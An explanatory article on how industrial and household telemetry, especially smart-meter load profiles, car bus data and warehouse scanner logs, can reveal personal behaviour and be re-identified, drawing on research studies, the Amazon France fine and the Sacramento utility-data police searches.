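# Inferring personal behaviour from industrial sensor and machine telemetry

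## What machine telemetry records

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a device records about itself and sends elsewhere, such as the power a house is drawing, the speed of a car or the minutes a machine has stood idle. Engineers collect it to bill customers, plan repairs and keep track of stock. Very little of it contains a name, but the readings vary with how people use the house, car or machine.

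In EU law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and all other data is non-personal. Telemetry is often classed as non-personal because it describes equipment, and the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers only personal data. This raises the questions of what someone can learn about people from equipment data, how reliably they can learn it, and whether rules based on categories of data are a sound response. Such rules apply according to the kind of data that someone collects or feeds to a model, so their soundness depends heavily on whether a model can derive restricted data from unrestricted data.

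The controller of a metal-stamping press might write one line to a log each time the press starts or stops, recording the time, the press's number and its new state. The factory keeps this log to find out why its presses lose time. But if the log shows a stop at 10:42 and a start at 10:55, a manager could also use it to ask what the operator was doing for those thirteen minutes.

### Electricity meters

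A smart meter measures a home's electricity at the single point where the supply enters and reports its readings over a network. Great Britain had over 42 million smart and advanced gas and electricity meters at the end of June 2026, 72% of all its meters, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the share of households with a smart meter at 94% in France, 100% in Denmark and 2% in Germany. The United States had about 119 million smart meters in 2022. *How many smart meters are installed in the United States*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), defines a smart meter as one that takes a reading at least every hour and delivers its readings to the utility and the customer at least once a day.

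The series of readings is the household's load profile, and the interval each reading covers is its granularity. In France each value is the average power drawn over one interval, measured to the watt. How fine the profile is, and who holds it, depends on what the customer has agreed to. CRE's *Modalités d’accès aux données collectées par le GRD* (2026), an access procedure drawn up under the French energy regulator, sets hourly values as the default, and these stay in the meter's memory. If the customer agrees to collection, the meter switches to half-hourly values and sends them to the grid operator every day. Some market arrangements shorten the interval to 15 minutes, and other data services shorten it to as little as 10. A supplier or third party needs the customer's consent to receive the profile. Customers can normally withdraw consent at any time, but if a contract depends on the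 profile, as in schemes where neighbours share locally generated power, they must leave the contract first.

Billing needs far less data than the meter records. Enedis, which runs 95% of the distribution grid in mainland France, collects one cumulative total a day from each meter and sends the totals to the supplier once a month. The meter stores hourly values for five months, according to Enedis' *Politique de confidentialité*, and the customer can have them erased.

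British customers choose whether their supplier receives smart meter readings half-hourly, daily or, in some cases, monthly. An in-home display updates the electricity figure every ten seconds, according to *Smart meter data access and privacy* by Smart Energy GB, the body that promotes the meters to the public. The government publication *Smart Meters Unlocking the Future* states that the equipment can also store at least 13 months of half-hourly readings.

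Britain is moving settlement to half-hourly data, which is bringing finer readings into the industry's systems. Settlement compares what each supplier's customers used with what the supplier bought. ScottishPower's *How does data sharing for customers with smart meters work?* treats settlement as a separate use from billing, with its own collection of half-hourly readings. Half of all metering points had moved by July 2026, according to SmartestEnergy's *Half-hourly metering milestone reached* (2026), and the industry expects to finish by May 2027.

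Smart Energy GB tells customers that the meter holds nothing that could identify them, such as a name or address, and does not record which appliances they switch on. Both statements are fair descriptions of what the meter stores. Enedis gives the same assurance about names and addresses, but adds that it matches each reading to a customer in its own systems. The readings are therefore pseudonymised, meaning that codes replace the names but someone can still link the codes back to people. The French procedure also warns that detailed readings can reveal customers' personal situations, which others can infer from total consumption even if the meter does not record them.

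Smart-meter readings also reach organisations other than the customer's supplier. In Britain, a central company connects the meters to suppliers, network operators and other authorised users, and researchers at SERL, a laboratory for smart-meter data, receive half-hourly readings from households that consent. Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Unique in the Smart Grid*, point to companies outside the grid that also hold consumption data, such as smart-plug companies, whose plugs send them the consumption of single devices.

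### Cars

The parts of a modern car exchange signals over an internal network called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. For example, the brakes, engine controller and dashboard all use the car's speed, and the bus lets them share it so that each doesn't need its own sensor. *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou, 2025) reviews recordings that include engine speed, sideways acceleration, steering angle and the positions of the brake, accelerator and clutch pedals. The pedal and steering signals also measure, fairly directly, how the driver's feet and hands move.

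Someone can collect a car's data by copying the raw traffic on its bus, or by plugging a device into its diagnostic socket and requesting particular values, which come back already decoded. Raw traffic is richer but harder to use, because manufacturers encode the signals differently from model to model. Six public research datasets of diagnostic data range from one reading every seven seconds to twenty a second, while the raw recordings that Kidmose and colleagues made in three of their cars contain roughly 1,000 to 2,500 a second.

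The bus dates from 1983 and has no encryption or authentication, so any device attached to it can read the traffic. Mechanics read it to find faults, and an insurer or fleet manager may fit a plug-in device that forwards part of it. Many recent cars also send selected readings, such as location, mileage and fault codes, to the manufacturer's connected services over their own mobile connection. Kidmose and colleagues list mechanical fault detection, insurance profiling, the supervision of young drivers and the detection of impaired driving among the uses for their recordings. All of these uses rely on the same signals, none of which includes the driver's name.

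### Warehouse scanners

A warehouse scanner reads the barcode on an item or shelf and sends a record of the scan to the stock system. GS1, the organisation behind the common barcode standards, also has a standard format for supply chain events. Each event records the object involved, the time, the place and the business context, according to GS1's *What is Electronic Product Code Information Services (EPCIS)?*. The list does not include the worker, and tracking a parcel does not require identifying them. Amazon similarly says that its own system queues orders by working backwards from the promised delivery time, follows items through the building and helps managers move staff between teams when orders peak.

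Machine telemetry usually records the worker as well, because someone has to operate the device. Employees in Amazon's French warehouses use scanners to identify themselves and receive instructions, according to the law firm BCLP's note *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine against Amazon France Logistique*. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the French data protection regulator's summary of its case against the company, describes how Amazon used the scans to produce indicators of each employee's quality of work, productivity and periods of inactivity, and kept them for 31 days. One indicator flagged any item that a worker stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous scan, and another flagged any scanner idle for ten minutes or more.

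CNIL found these indicators unlawful and fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million two years later. The court held that the indicators were lawful but that keeping all of them for 31 days was not.

Amazon explained the idle-time indicator by saying that a long gap points to a failure in the supply chain. That is plausible, but a gap looks the same in the data whether a delivery has failed to arrive or a worker has sat down. The scanners also cannot fully follow some work, and Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* gives moving bins and training new colleagues as examples.

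### Production machines and control rooms

A controller, which is a small industrial computer, switches the motors and reads the sensors on a machine such as a press, lathe or packaging line. The controller, or software connected to it, typically logs each start, stop, fault and tool change as it happens. Many systems also store part counts, temperatures and motor currents at fixed intervals, which can be minutes or fractions of a second. Maintenance staff, production planners and sometimes the machine's manufacturer, under a service contract, use the data to predict breakdowns and to see how much of a shift each machine spends making parts.

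A control-room log, in a power station or chemical plant for instance, is more directly about people because it records what the operators do as well as what the plant does. It might show that an alarm sounded at 03:12, somebody acknowledged it at 03:15, and somebody changed a valve setting a minute later. Engineers need that sequence to reconstruct a fault. Each entry may include a personal login, or only the number of a workstation that the whole shift shares.

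Sergeeva, Negri-Ribalta and Lenzini (2025) observe in *Identifying Ethical Challenges in XR Implementations in the Industrial Domain* that sensors in excavators, snow groomers and similar vehicles usually run throughout operation. They studied adding headsets, cameras and further sensors to such machines, and warn that an employer could use the resulting data to assess staff, a worry their workshop participants also raised. Their position paper draws on a few small workshops and three expert interviews, so it is decent evidence that workers and developers anticipate this problem, but it does not show how accurate such assessments would be.

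### Inference, re-identification and attribution

The press log makes it possible to separate three things that discussions of telemetry tend to run together.

Inference means deriving an unrecorded fact from recorded data. If a press controller records a stop at 10:42, someone reading the log might infer that the operator took a break. That may be wrong, since the press could have jammed or run out of sheet metal. A fault code next to the stop would make a break less likely, and a stop at about the same time every working day would make one more likely. Someone could reason this way without knowing the factory or the operator, even from a file with every label removed.

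Re-identification is linking a record without a name to the person or household it came from. An unlabelled machine log can be linked to its machine in the same way. Suppose a factory deletes the press numbers from this month's logs and gives the logs to a consultant who still has last month's log for press 7. Press 7 is slow on each stroke and takes unusually long to restart. One of the unlabelled logs has the same quirks, so the consultant can tell it comes from press 7. The match may rest entirely on a worn motor, and the consultant can't learn from it who was working there or anything about their breaks.

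Attribution is deciding which of several possible people was using a machine at the time of a record. The press log alone is not enough for this, but the shift roster lists one operator at press 7 from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m., so a manager can link the 10:42 log entry to that operator without working out why the press stopped. The roster is auxiliary data, meaning other information that someone combines with telemetry to learn more. If the log included the press number from the start, the manager does not need to re-identify anything either.

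The steps can also fail separately. If two operators swapped places that morning without telling anyone, the manager may be right about the break and the press and still blame the wrong person. A claim such as "this operator took thirteen minutes off" needs every step behind it to be right. If the log arrived without its press number, the claim depends on three steps. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole claim is right only about 73% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, so this figure is a rough guide, but it is a reason to distrust any single accuracy number for "what telemetry reveals".

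The number of steps needed to infer a person's behaviour from machine data depends on who holds the data. At Amazon's warehouses, the scanner's login already identified the worker, so the only step left was to infer what the worker was doing during a gap in the scans. Enedis holds the key that links meters to customers, so it doesn't need to re-identify a household, whereas an outsider with unnamed load profiles does. Voyez and colleagues, in their research on French meters, distinguish between what a profile reveals about a home and whether someone can trace the profile back to it. An insurer knows which car a recording came from and who bought the policy, but may not know which family member was driving. If a person lives alone, almost all the electricity use a meter records is theirs, but in a household of four the meter doesn't record who used the kettle.

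## Inference of behaviour from electricity readings

An electricity meter records only the total power a home draws, so what the residents are doing has to be inferred from that total. One way is to identify individual appliances within it. Another is to train a statistical model, without identifying appliances, on homes whose residents have described themselves, and then apply it to other homes. Readings too coarse to detect a kettle can still be enough to estimate the size of the house.

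### Finding appliances in the total

Non-intrusive load monitoring identifies the appliances in use from total electricity readings, without a sensor attached to each appliance. The idea goes back to a 1992 paper by George Hart. In the classic method, software looks for sudden changes in the total, pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size, and compares the pairs with a list of known appliances.

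Suppose a home is drawing 150 W at seven in the morning. The total jumps to 2,150 W at 7:02 and to 2,250 W at 7:04, then drops to 250 W at 7:05 and back to 150 W at 7:24. The 2,000 W rise at 7:02 matches the fall at 7:05, so something drew 2,000 W for three minutes. The 100 W rise at 7:04 matches the fall at 7:24, so something else drew 100 W for twenty minutes. A kettle fits the larger pair and a fridge compressor fits the smaller one. An analyst might then make the further guess that somebody was up and making tea at 7:02.

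This matching can fail in several ways. A fan heater run for three minutes looks just like a kettle. Two appliances that switch on between consecutive readings appear as one large jump. Some machines, such as variable-speed heat pumps, change their power gradually and leave no clean steps to pair. Newer methods replace the matching with statistical models or neural networks, but these also estimate each appliance's use from a stretch of total readings and can only use patterns that the readings are detailed enough to show.

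Those patterns disappear quickly as the intervals lengthen. A 2,000 W kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, as does a 200 W device that stays on for half an hour, so a half-hourly meter gives the same reading for both. The kettle adds an average of 400 W to the load over a 15-minute interval, but only 100 W over an hour. Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, in *Predicting Socio-Demographic Characteristics from Load Profiles with Varying Time Granularities* (2025), note that a kettle's peak is detectable in 15-minute data but not in hourly data.

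It is easier to see a peak in the readings than to identify what caused it. The same paper summarises a 2015 study by Eibl and Engel, who found that detection gets worse once the interval between readings exceeds half the time an appliance stays on. For the three-minute kettle, that limit is 90 seconds. At 15-minute intervals, their method could detect little apart from lighting, which often stays on for hours. The method missed more uses as the intervals grew, but the uses it did report were about as likely to be correct. By this measure, the ten-second readings on a British in-home display are frequent enough to reveal a kettle, but the half-hourly readings sent to suppliers are not.

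Methods for detecting appliance use make errors even with fine-grained readings. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) ran six methods, from Hart's to recent neural networks, on minute-by-minute recordings of British and American homes. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of real appliance uses that the method finds with the share of its reported uses that are real. A method that achieves 70% on both scores 0.7. Over eleven test days, the average F1 on unaltered readings ranged from 0.23 to 0.93, and on nine of those days it was between 0.49 and 0.84. The recordings date from 2011 and 2013 and cover only a handful of homes, so they are weak evidence about homes in general. They do suggest that someone with minute-level data can get a useful but error-prone record of when larger appliances are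 used.

### Predicting traits from a week of readings

An observer can infer what kind of household lives in a home without identifying individual appliances. They need load profiles from some households whose traits they already know, perhaps from a survey or a leaked dataset. They summarise each profile in a few dozen numbers, such as total use, evening use and the lowest reading, and train a classifier to predict the traits from those numbers. The classifier then estimates the traits of other households from their load profiles alone.

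Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, tested how much this inference depends on the interval between readings. They used 15-minute readings from 1,589 suburban households in Upper Austria, collected from autumn 2017 to autumn 2018. Because of gaps in the data, only 1,208 households were usable. They split each household's year into 52 weeks, giving 62,816 household-weeks, and then summed neighbouring readings to imitate meters that record less often. A week contains 672 readings at 15-minute intervals, 168 at one-hour intervals, and a single total at seven days.

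The classifier predicted the answers to eight yes-or-no questions, with the true answers taken from a questionnaire. Four concerned the dwelling: whether it was an apartment, was what the dataset calls a split house, was larger than 100 square metres, and was heated by a heat pump. The other four were whether the household owned its home, had more than two residents, had a sauna, and had a swimming pool. Each input was one week of readings from any part of the year, so the classifier had to work on both winter and summer data.

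Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor score for this task. Of the 1,208 households 952 had no sauna, so a program that always answered "no sauna" would be right 79% of the time without looking at the data. The researchers therefore relied on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes. TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones:

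$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for random guessing and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong. For example, if half of 100 homes have more than two residents and a classifier sorts 40 of each half correctly, there are 40 true positives, 40 true negatives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, so the MCC is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6. When the two groups are the same size and the errors are evenly split, an MCC of 0.6 therefore means the classifier is right about 80% of the time.

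With 15-minute readings, the best classifier scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on heat pumps, apartments and large homes, and 0.57 on households of more than two people. Those households made up about half the sample, so 0.57 corresponds to roughly 78 correct answers in 100, against 50 for a coin toss. Radovanovic and colleagues classify scores from 0.4 to 0.7 as a moderate relationship, from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, and below 0.2 as no better than guessing.

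Going from 15-minute to hourly readings removes three quarters of the data but barely lowers the classifier's scores. The household-size score, for example, drops from 0.57 to 0.54. Most scores then fall as the interval lengthens from two hours to a day, and level off again from one day to seven. At these longest intervals, the scores for heat pumps, apartments and large homes are about 0.36, which is weak but still better than guessing. Hourly readings, which French meters store by default, are enough to hide the use of a kettle, but they do very little to conceal how many people live in a home. Daily totals conceal this much better.

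Adding readings together hides some household traits faster than others. The lowest reading was usually the best clue to a large home, because a large home has more equipment that never switches off, and this constant load remains visible in combined readings. The evidence for a swimming pool faded faster because it came from variation in the pump's electricity use, especially in the evening and at night. Features that the researchers chose by hand worked about as well as those a neural network learned, so more elaborate methods gave little advantage.

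Errors in the labels probably lowered these scores. People may have filled in the questionnaire wrongly, and each household kept the same labels for the whole year, so a home with a pool counted as a pool home even in a week when the pump was off or the family was away. The team reduced this second problem by testing pools only from May to September and saunas only from November to March.

The way the test data were chosen may also have raised the scores. The researchers set aside 10% of the household-weeks for testing, and they do not describe keeping all of a household's weeks together. If the classifier trained on 47 weeks from one home and was tested on the other five, it could do well partly by recognising the home, since load profiles can be distinctive enough to identify a household. It would then score lower on a home it had never seen. This may account for part of the gap between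 these results and those of Beckel and colleagues, who in 2014 scored only 0.18 to 0.34 on similar traits with half-hourly Irish data. The plateau from one day to seven is also less reliable than the hourly one, because the team took its hand-chosen features from research on half-hourly readings, and many of them lose their meaning when the intervals are longer than a day.

Most of the eight traits describe a building or its equipment, but a pool or a sauna can be a sign of wealth, and the researchers warn that insurers, landlords or lenders could use the traits that way. Earlier attempts to predict more personal traits were less accurate. In 2016, Viegas and colleagues detected children with just over 70% accuracy, but predicted income and education with only about 60% accuracy.

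Sleep, illness and religious practice are even further removed from the electricity readings. An analyst might infer bedtime from when the evening load drops, or a fast from cooking before dawn. Each guess adds an inference from the appliance to the person and another from the person to the reason, and neither the appliance scores nor the trait scores above test those inferences. Detecting occupancy requires fewer inferences, and two research groups published methods for doing it from electricity data as early as 2013.

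### Hiding appliance use with a battery

A household can also change its meter readings. Zhang and Mustafa simulated a home battery that adds false appliance use to the load profile. The meter records the home's real consumption plus what the battery draws or minus what it supplies. If the battery charges in the exact pattern of a kettle, the readings show a kettle that nobody used, and discharging in that pattern can cancel out a real one.

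The researchers programmed the battery to replay ten patterns recorded from real appliances in one British house. At each decision point, a controller chose either to do nothing or to replay one of the patterns by charging or discharging the battery. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. A separate neural network had learned to reproduce ordinary load profiles, and the controller's reward increased as this network reproduced the altered profiles less accurately. The training did not include the methods that an attacker would use.

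The defence worked well against all six methods, cutting their average F1 score by 79% on the British recordings and 80% on the American ones. On the main British test day the score fell from 0.77 to 0.16. The defence worked less well on a winter day in the same house, when the score fell only to 0.36, and in another house, where it fell from 0.84 to 0.57.

The battery needs to be fairly large. The main tests assumed that it could store 8 kWh and move 8 kWh a day, which is more than half of what the average household in the Austrian study used in a day. With 2 kWh of storage, the cut in F1 shrank to 33%. In the simulation, the battery saved more on electricity than its wear cost, because it charged when power was cheap and discharged when it was expensive.

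Protection would probably be weaker in a real home, because the simulated battery wasted no energy and the six methods had no chance to adapt. Someone who knew that a home had such a battery could train on altered load profiles and learn to identify appliances despite it, which Zhang and Mustafa say still needs testing. They also measured only whether the defence hides appliances. A battery shifts when a home draws electricity but hardly changes the weekly total, so it probably does little to hide a large home or a heat pump from a classifier that uses only that total. The controller must also know the home's real consumption, and if it sends that data to the manufacturer, the manufacturer could identify the appliances.

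### Police searches in Sacramento

For about a decade, police in Sacramento, California, used data on electricity use across the whole city to look for homes where people were illegally growing cannabis under lamps. The data came from the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned electricity company with 650,000 customers.

The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the practice, describes how it worked from July 2023. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD for every customer in a list of postal districts who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. SMUD sent back their names, addresses and total use. The police removed addresses outside the city, and SMUD then checked which of the remaining homes had a 12-hour or 18-hour pattern of use. Growers commonly give young cannabis plants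 18 hours of light a day and mature ones 12, so their lamps produce high consumption for 18 or 12 hours at a time.

Long blocks of high electricity use were much easier to detect than a kettle. Under Eibl and Engel's rule of thumb, a lamp that stays on for 12 hours can be detected from readings taken up to six hours apart. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation that represented the residents who sued, says that SMUD searched hourly readings for the patterns. It was harder to work out why a home had a long block of high use.

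Many households use a lot of electricity for reasons unrelated to cannabis. The residents' lawyers listed electric heating, air conditioning, a large house, a heated pool, Christmas lights, cryptocurrency mining and growing vegetables in a tent. The City of Sacramento accepted that its filtered lists sometimes included people who were not growing cannabis. According to EFF, one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh in the previous month, enough to exceed the threshold. The threshold was lowered from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 by 2023. The city says this was because growers had switched to more efficient equipment to escape detection.

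Alfonso Nguyen, a college counsellor and one of the residents who sued, has a spinal cord injury that prevents his body from regulating its temperature. Nguyen (2025) says in a sworn statement that he has to run heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly and charges an electric wheelchair at home. In May 2020 two sheriff's deputies arrived unannounced at his gate. EFF says they were acting on a mistaken tip from SMUD, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened him with arrest when he refused to let them search. His electricity use reflected his health, which is private, but the people reading the data took it as a sign of a crime.

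Analysts used ethnicity as well as electricity readings. EFF quotes one SMUD note that marked a home as suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian". The police also sent their warning letters only in English and Chinese. Using ethnicity as auxiliary data skewed the errors towards one group of customers.

The police generally sent a letter to homes that used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh, warning that the property might have been used to grow cannabis and giving 30 days to correct any violation. If nobody replied, they asked SMUD for newer data and investigated if the high use had continued. They investigated homes above 8,000 kWh, and people they had dealt with before, without first sending a letter, and applied for a search warrant if they found enough evidence.

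### Base rates and false alarms

SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips to police, by EFF's count. The city's strongest evidence that the tips were useful is an expert's finding that nearly 97% of its investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD data. That figure doesn't measure what share of tips pointed to a grower, which is what matters to a household that receives a letter. It also doesn't show that other methods would have failed, since the police were mostly following SMUD's tips.

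The share of correct tips depends heavily on how rare growers are. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 650,000 customers. If 650 of the homes, one in a thousand, contain an illegal grow, and the search flags 90% of them and 1% of the innocent homes, the police get a list of 585 growers' homes and about 6,494 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the addresses on the list belong to growers, even though the search classifies about 99% of homes correctly.

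Lowering the threshold can make this worse. If a lower threshold raised detection from 90% to 95% and false alarms from 1% to 3%, the search would find about 30 more growers but flag about 13,000 more innocent homes. The share of flagged homes with growers would fall to 3%. A more precise filter that cut false alarms to 0.1% would raise that share to close to half. The filter for 12-hour and 18-hour patterns presumably helped by reducing false alarms, since most large homes don't switch a heavy load on and off at set times.

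Checking a home's electricity readings again can catch most false alarms that arise by chance, but not those with a lasting cause. Nguyen's heat pumps run every month, so new readings from his home would only confirm the old ones. A different kind of evidence, such as an inspection from the street, is more useful because innocent causes of high electricity use do not usually also make a house look like a cannabis farm.

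The same problem affects trait prediction. With 15-minute readings, the Austrian classifier had a precision of 63% for swimming pools, so more than a third of the homes it flagged had no pool. About 27% of the households in the sample had pools, and the classifier's published accuracy and precision imply that it found roughly 70% of them and wrongly flagged about one in six of the other homes. If only 5% of homes had pools, the same error rates would mean that only about one in five flagged homes had one.

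### The ruling of November 2025

The city's main legal defence was that police never received interval readings, only monthly totals and the result of a filter, which the city argued revealed nothing meaningful about life inside the home. The city relied on *People v. Stanley*, a 1999 California appeal case in which police had used a meter on a utility pole to measure the electricity going to a house. The court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in that quantity, because it does not show whether the power is used to fire pottery or to grow orchids, tomatoes or marijuana. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) made the same argument.

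This argument is hard to reconcile with the programme it defended. If a total can't show what the power is for, it is weak evidence of cannabis. If the 12-hour filter makes that evidence stronger, it does so by revealing something about what happens in the home. EFF pressed the second point, noting that SMUD analysed the detailed readings at the request of the police and gave them its conclusions.

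On 20 November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled for two of the residents on narrower grounds. Section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code requires publicly owned electricity companies to keep customer data confidential. Another state law allows disclosure for an "ongoing investigation", a phrase SMUD had printed on the request form it gave the police. The judge found that regular requests covering whole postal districts, with no report of a particular crime, were not an investigation. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) rejected the claim that the searches violated the state constitution and all claims against the city and its police chief. The ruling therefore rests on a duty of confidentiality, not on what load profiles can reveal.

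The accompanying order, the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), requires SMUD to stop giving police customer information by postal district unless there is an ongoing investigation. By then the Sacramento police had made no such request for more than a year. The order covers only disclosure, so it does not stop SMUD from looking for the same patterns in its customers' readings for its own purposes.

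## Re-identification of households in data without names

Sacramento's electricity company knew whose readings it was searching. Other organisations publish load profiles without names for researchers and grid planners, who need realistic data but don't need to know whose it is. The Swiss utility CKW, for example, continuously publishes 15-minute readings from more than 100,000 homes and small businesses, according to *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (Kaiser, Kreft and colleagues, 2026).

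Publishers disagree about how well removing names protects households. The Spanish supplier GoiEner replaced each supply-point number with a code computed from it and treated the result as non-personal, according to *An electricity smart meter dataset of Spanish households* (2024). The documentation for a Sri Lankan dataset, *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (2026), describes even indirect identification as impossible. Kaiser and colleagues, who released readings from 2,447 Swiss meters, warn that customers can use a bill to find their own profiles.

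The risk of re-identification depends on whether a household's load profile is unique and whether it is recognisable. A household is unique if no other record in the dataset matches a few of its known readings. It is recognisable if someone who has its profile for one week can find it again in a different week, when the readings have changed. A home that drew 1,283 W and then 911 W on Tuesday evening may be unique that evening but look like thousands of others a week later. A home with a pool pump on a timer may be recognisable all summer.

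### Uniqueness

Voyez and colleagues measure uniqueness by taking k consecutive readings from every household, starting at the same time t, and counting the households whose readings nobody else shares:

$$u_t^k = \frac{|U(S_t^k)|}{|S_t^k|}$$

S is the set of all k-reading sequences, and U is the set of those that occur only once. These invented readings, in watts, illustrate this for four households.

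| Household | 18:00 | 18:30 | 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 430 | 320 |
| B | 210 | 430 | 360 |
| C | 210 | 470 | 320 |
| D | 240 | 430 | 320 |

Someone who knows only the 18:00 reading can single out D, so uniqueness is 1/4. Adding the 18:30 reading also singles out C, raising uniqueness to 2/4, and with all three readings every household is unique. Rounding to the nearest 100 W makes A and D identical and lowers uniqueness to 2/4. Rounding to the nearest kilowatt turns every reading into zero, so no household is unique.

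Uniqueness understates the chance of a correct match. With two exact readings, homes A and B look alike, but someone who picks one of them at random will be right half the time. The average chance over the four homes is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 4, or 75%. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) calls this average "correctness".

In 2022, Voyez and colleagues calculated how many French households had unique electricity readings, using about 2.5 million half-hourly load profiles and 25 million daily ones recorded between September 2020 and September 2021. Hardly any household was unique on a single reading. Five consecutive half-hourly readings made more than 90% of households unique, and three consecutive daily readings were enough to reach 90%.

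So few readings are needed because even three in a row have far more common combinations than there are households. Most half-hourly readings fall between 500 and 1,500 W, so a meter that records to the watt gives about a thousand common values, and three readings give roughly a billion common combinations. Uniqueness stops rising at about 96%, which the researchers attribute to readings of zero.

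Rounding reduces the number of possible combinations of readings. When half-hourly readings were rounded to the nearest 100 W, each had only about ten common values, and 40% of the profiles were unique after seven readings. When they were rounded to the nearest kilowatt, almost 0.5% were unique, which is still about 12,500 households. Daily totals are larger numbers, so rounding removes less information. About 40% of the 25 million households were still unique over a week when their daily totals were rounded to the nearest kilowatt-hour.

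These percentages describe uniqueness within a dataset. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), on the same problem in medical records, explains that a person who is unique in a sample may share the same attributes with someone outside it, so a match could be a coincidence. This is a real limit for the French half-hourly data, which covered less than a tenth of the country's households. But the attacker can rule out such a coincidence if they know that the target is in the dataset, for instance because the target is a neighbour who mentioned taking part in a trial.

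### What an attacker has to know

Matching on uniqueness works only if the attacker already has some of the target's readings from the period the dataset covers. Five exact half-hourly readings are hard to get. The supplier, or anyone who gets into the customer's online account, may have them, but they can usually see the whole profile already. They learn something new mainly when the dataset includes extra information, such as survey answers about income. A smart-plug company also has exact readings, but only for the devices connected to its plugs, while the dataset records the household's total consumption.

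An attacker could more realistically learn a household's electricity use from a bill. Kaya and Gursoy (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Re-Identification Attacks and Local Differential Privacy-Based Solutions*, tested attacks using monthly totals from one London dataset and two Australian ones, each with between 2,600 and 4,400 households. With one exact monthly total, an attacker could single out fewer than 20% of households, but with two they could single out at least 80%, and with three almost all. The attacker could then read the rest of the household's record and see, for example, in which months the home was nearly empty.

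The attacker must know the monthly totals fairly exactly for the matching to work. When the attacker knew each total only to within a range of 100 kWh, such as 800 to 900, almost no household was unique, even with five months of data. A neighbour who guesses that a family uses about 800 kWh a month therefore learns little from the matching, but someone who photographs two bills may learn a great deal. The datasets were also small, and two bills would single out a smaller share of homes among millions.

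Kaiser and colleagues also considered other kinds of auxiliary data when they prepared the Swiss dataset. A home's readings show when it first fed solar power into the grid, and a neighbour may remember when the panels went up, so they deleted the whole year of installation from such profiles. They removed three meters because another publication had revealed the installation date, and 33 more because unusually large equipment or solar output might have identified the home. They also withheld most of the codes that group the meters of one apartment building, since a resident who found their own profile could have used the code to find a neighbour's.

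These precautions deal with facts that the publisher can foresee. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) adds work schedules and known habits to what an attacker might match. For example, someone who knew that a household had spent a fortnight abroad could look for the one home whose electricity use fell during those weeks, though there is less evidence for this kind of matching than for matching against bills. New markets may also give attackers exact figures to match. In peer-to-peer energy trading, where households sell surplus power to one another, records derived from meters pass through billing and settlement processes that other participants can see, according to *A Review of Cybersecurity Issues in Smart Meter-Based Energy Trading* (2026).

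### Finding the same household in another week

Publishers can block matching on monthly bills by changing each household's code every week, so that no code covers a full month of readings. This defence fails if someone can tell which codes belong to the same home.

Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*, tried to do that with hourly readings from customers of the British supplier EDF UK. They trained a neural network on 40 weeks of data from 5,139 households. The network turns a week of 168 readings into an embedding, here a list of 32 numbers that summarises the week. During training, it received two weeks from one home and one week from another, and the training program adjusted it to reduce this score:

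$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + 1\big)$$

In the formula, a and p are the embeddings of two weeks from the same home, n is the embedding of a week from a different home, and d is the distance between two embeddings. The score is zero only when n is at least 1 further from a than p is. The network therefore learns features that stay stable within a household from week to week and differ between households.

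To test re-identification, the researchers took each home's profile from week 42 and looked for the nearest embedding among those of all 5,139 homes in week 41. The nearest embedding belonged to the right home 54.5% of the time, compared with 0.02% for random guessing and 14.7% for the best earlier method on the same data. The right home was among the ten nearest 81.9% of the time. When the attacker also had gas readings, the best network found the right home 73.4% of the time.

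The attack doesn't require a history of the target. The researchers repeated the test on 5,139 homes that the network had never seen, and accuracy fell only to 52.2%. An attacker could therefore train the network on data from someone else's customers, perhaps an open dataset, and then apply it to a new release. But accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. It was 29.2% with 67,309 homes, and a national dataset would be hundreds of times larger.

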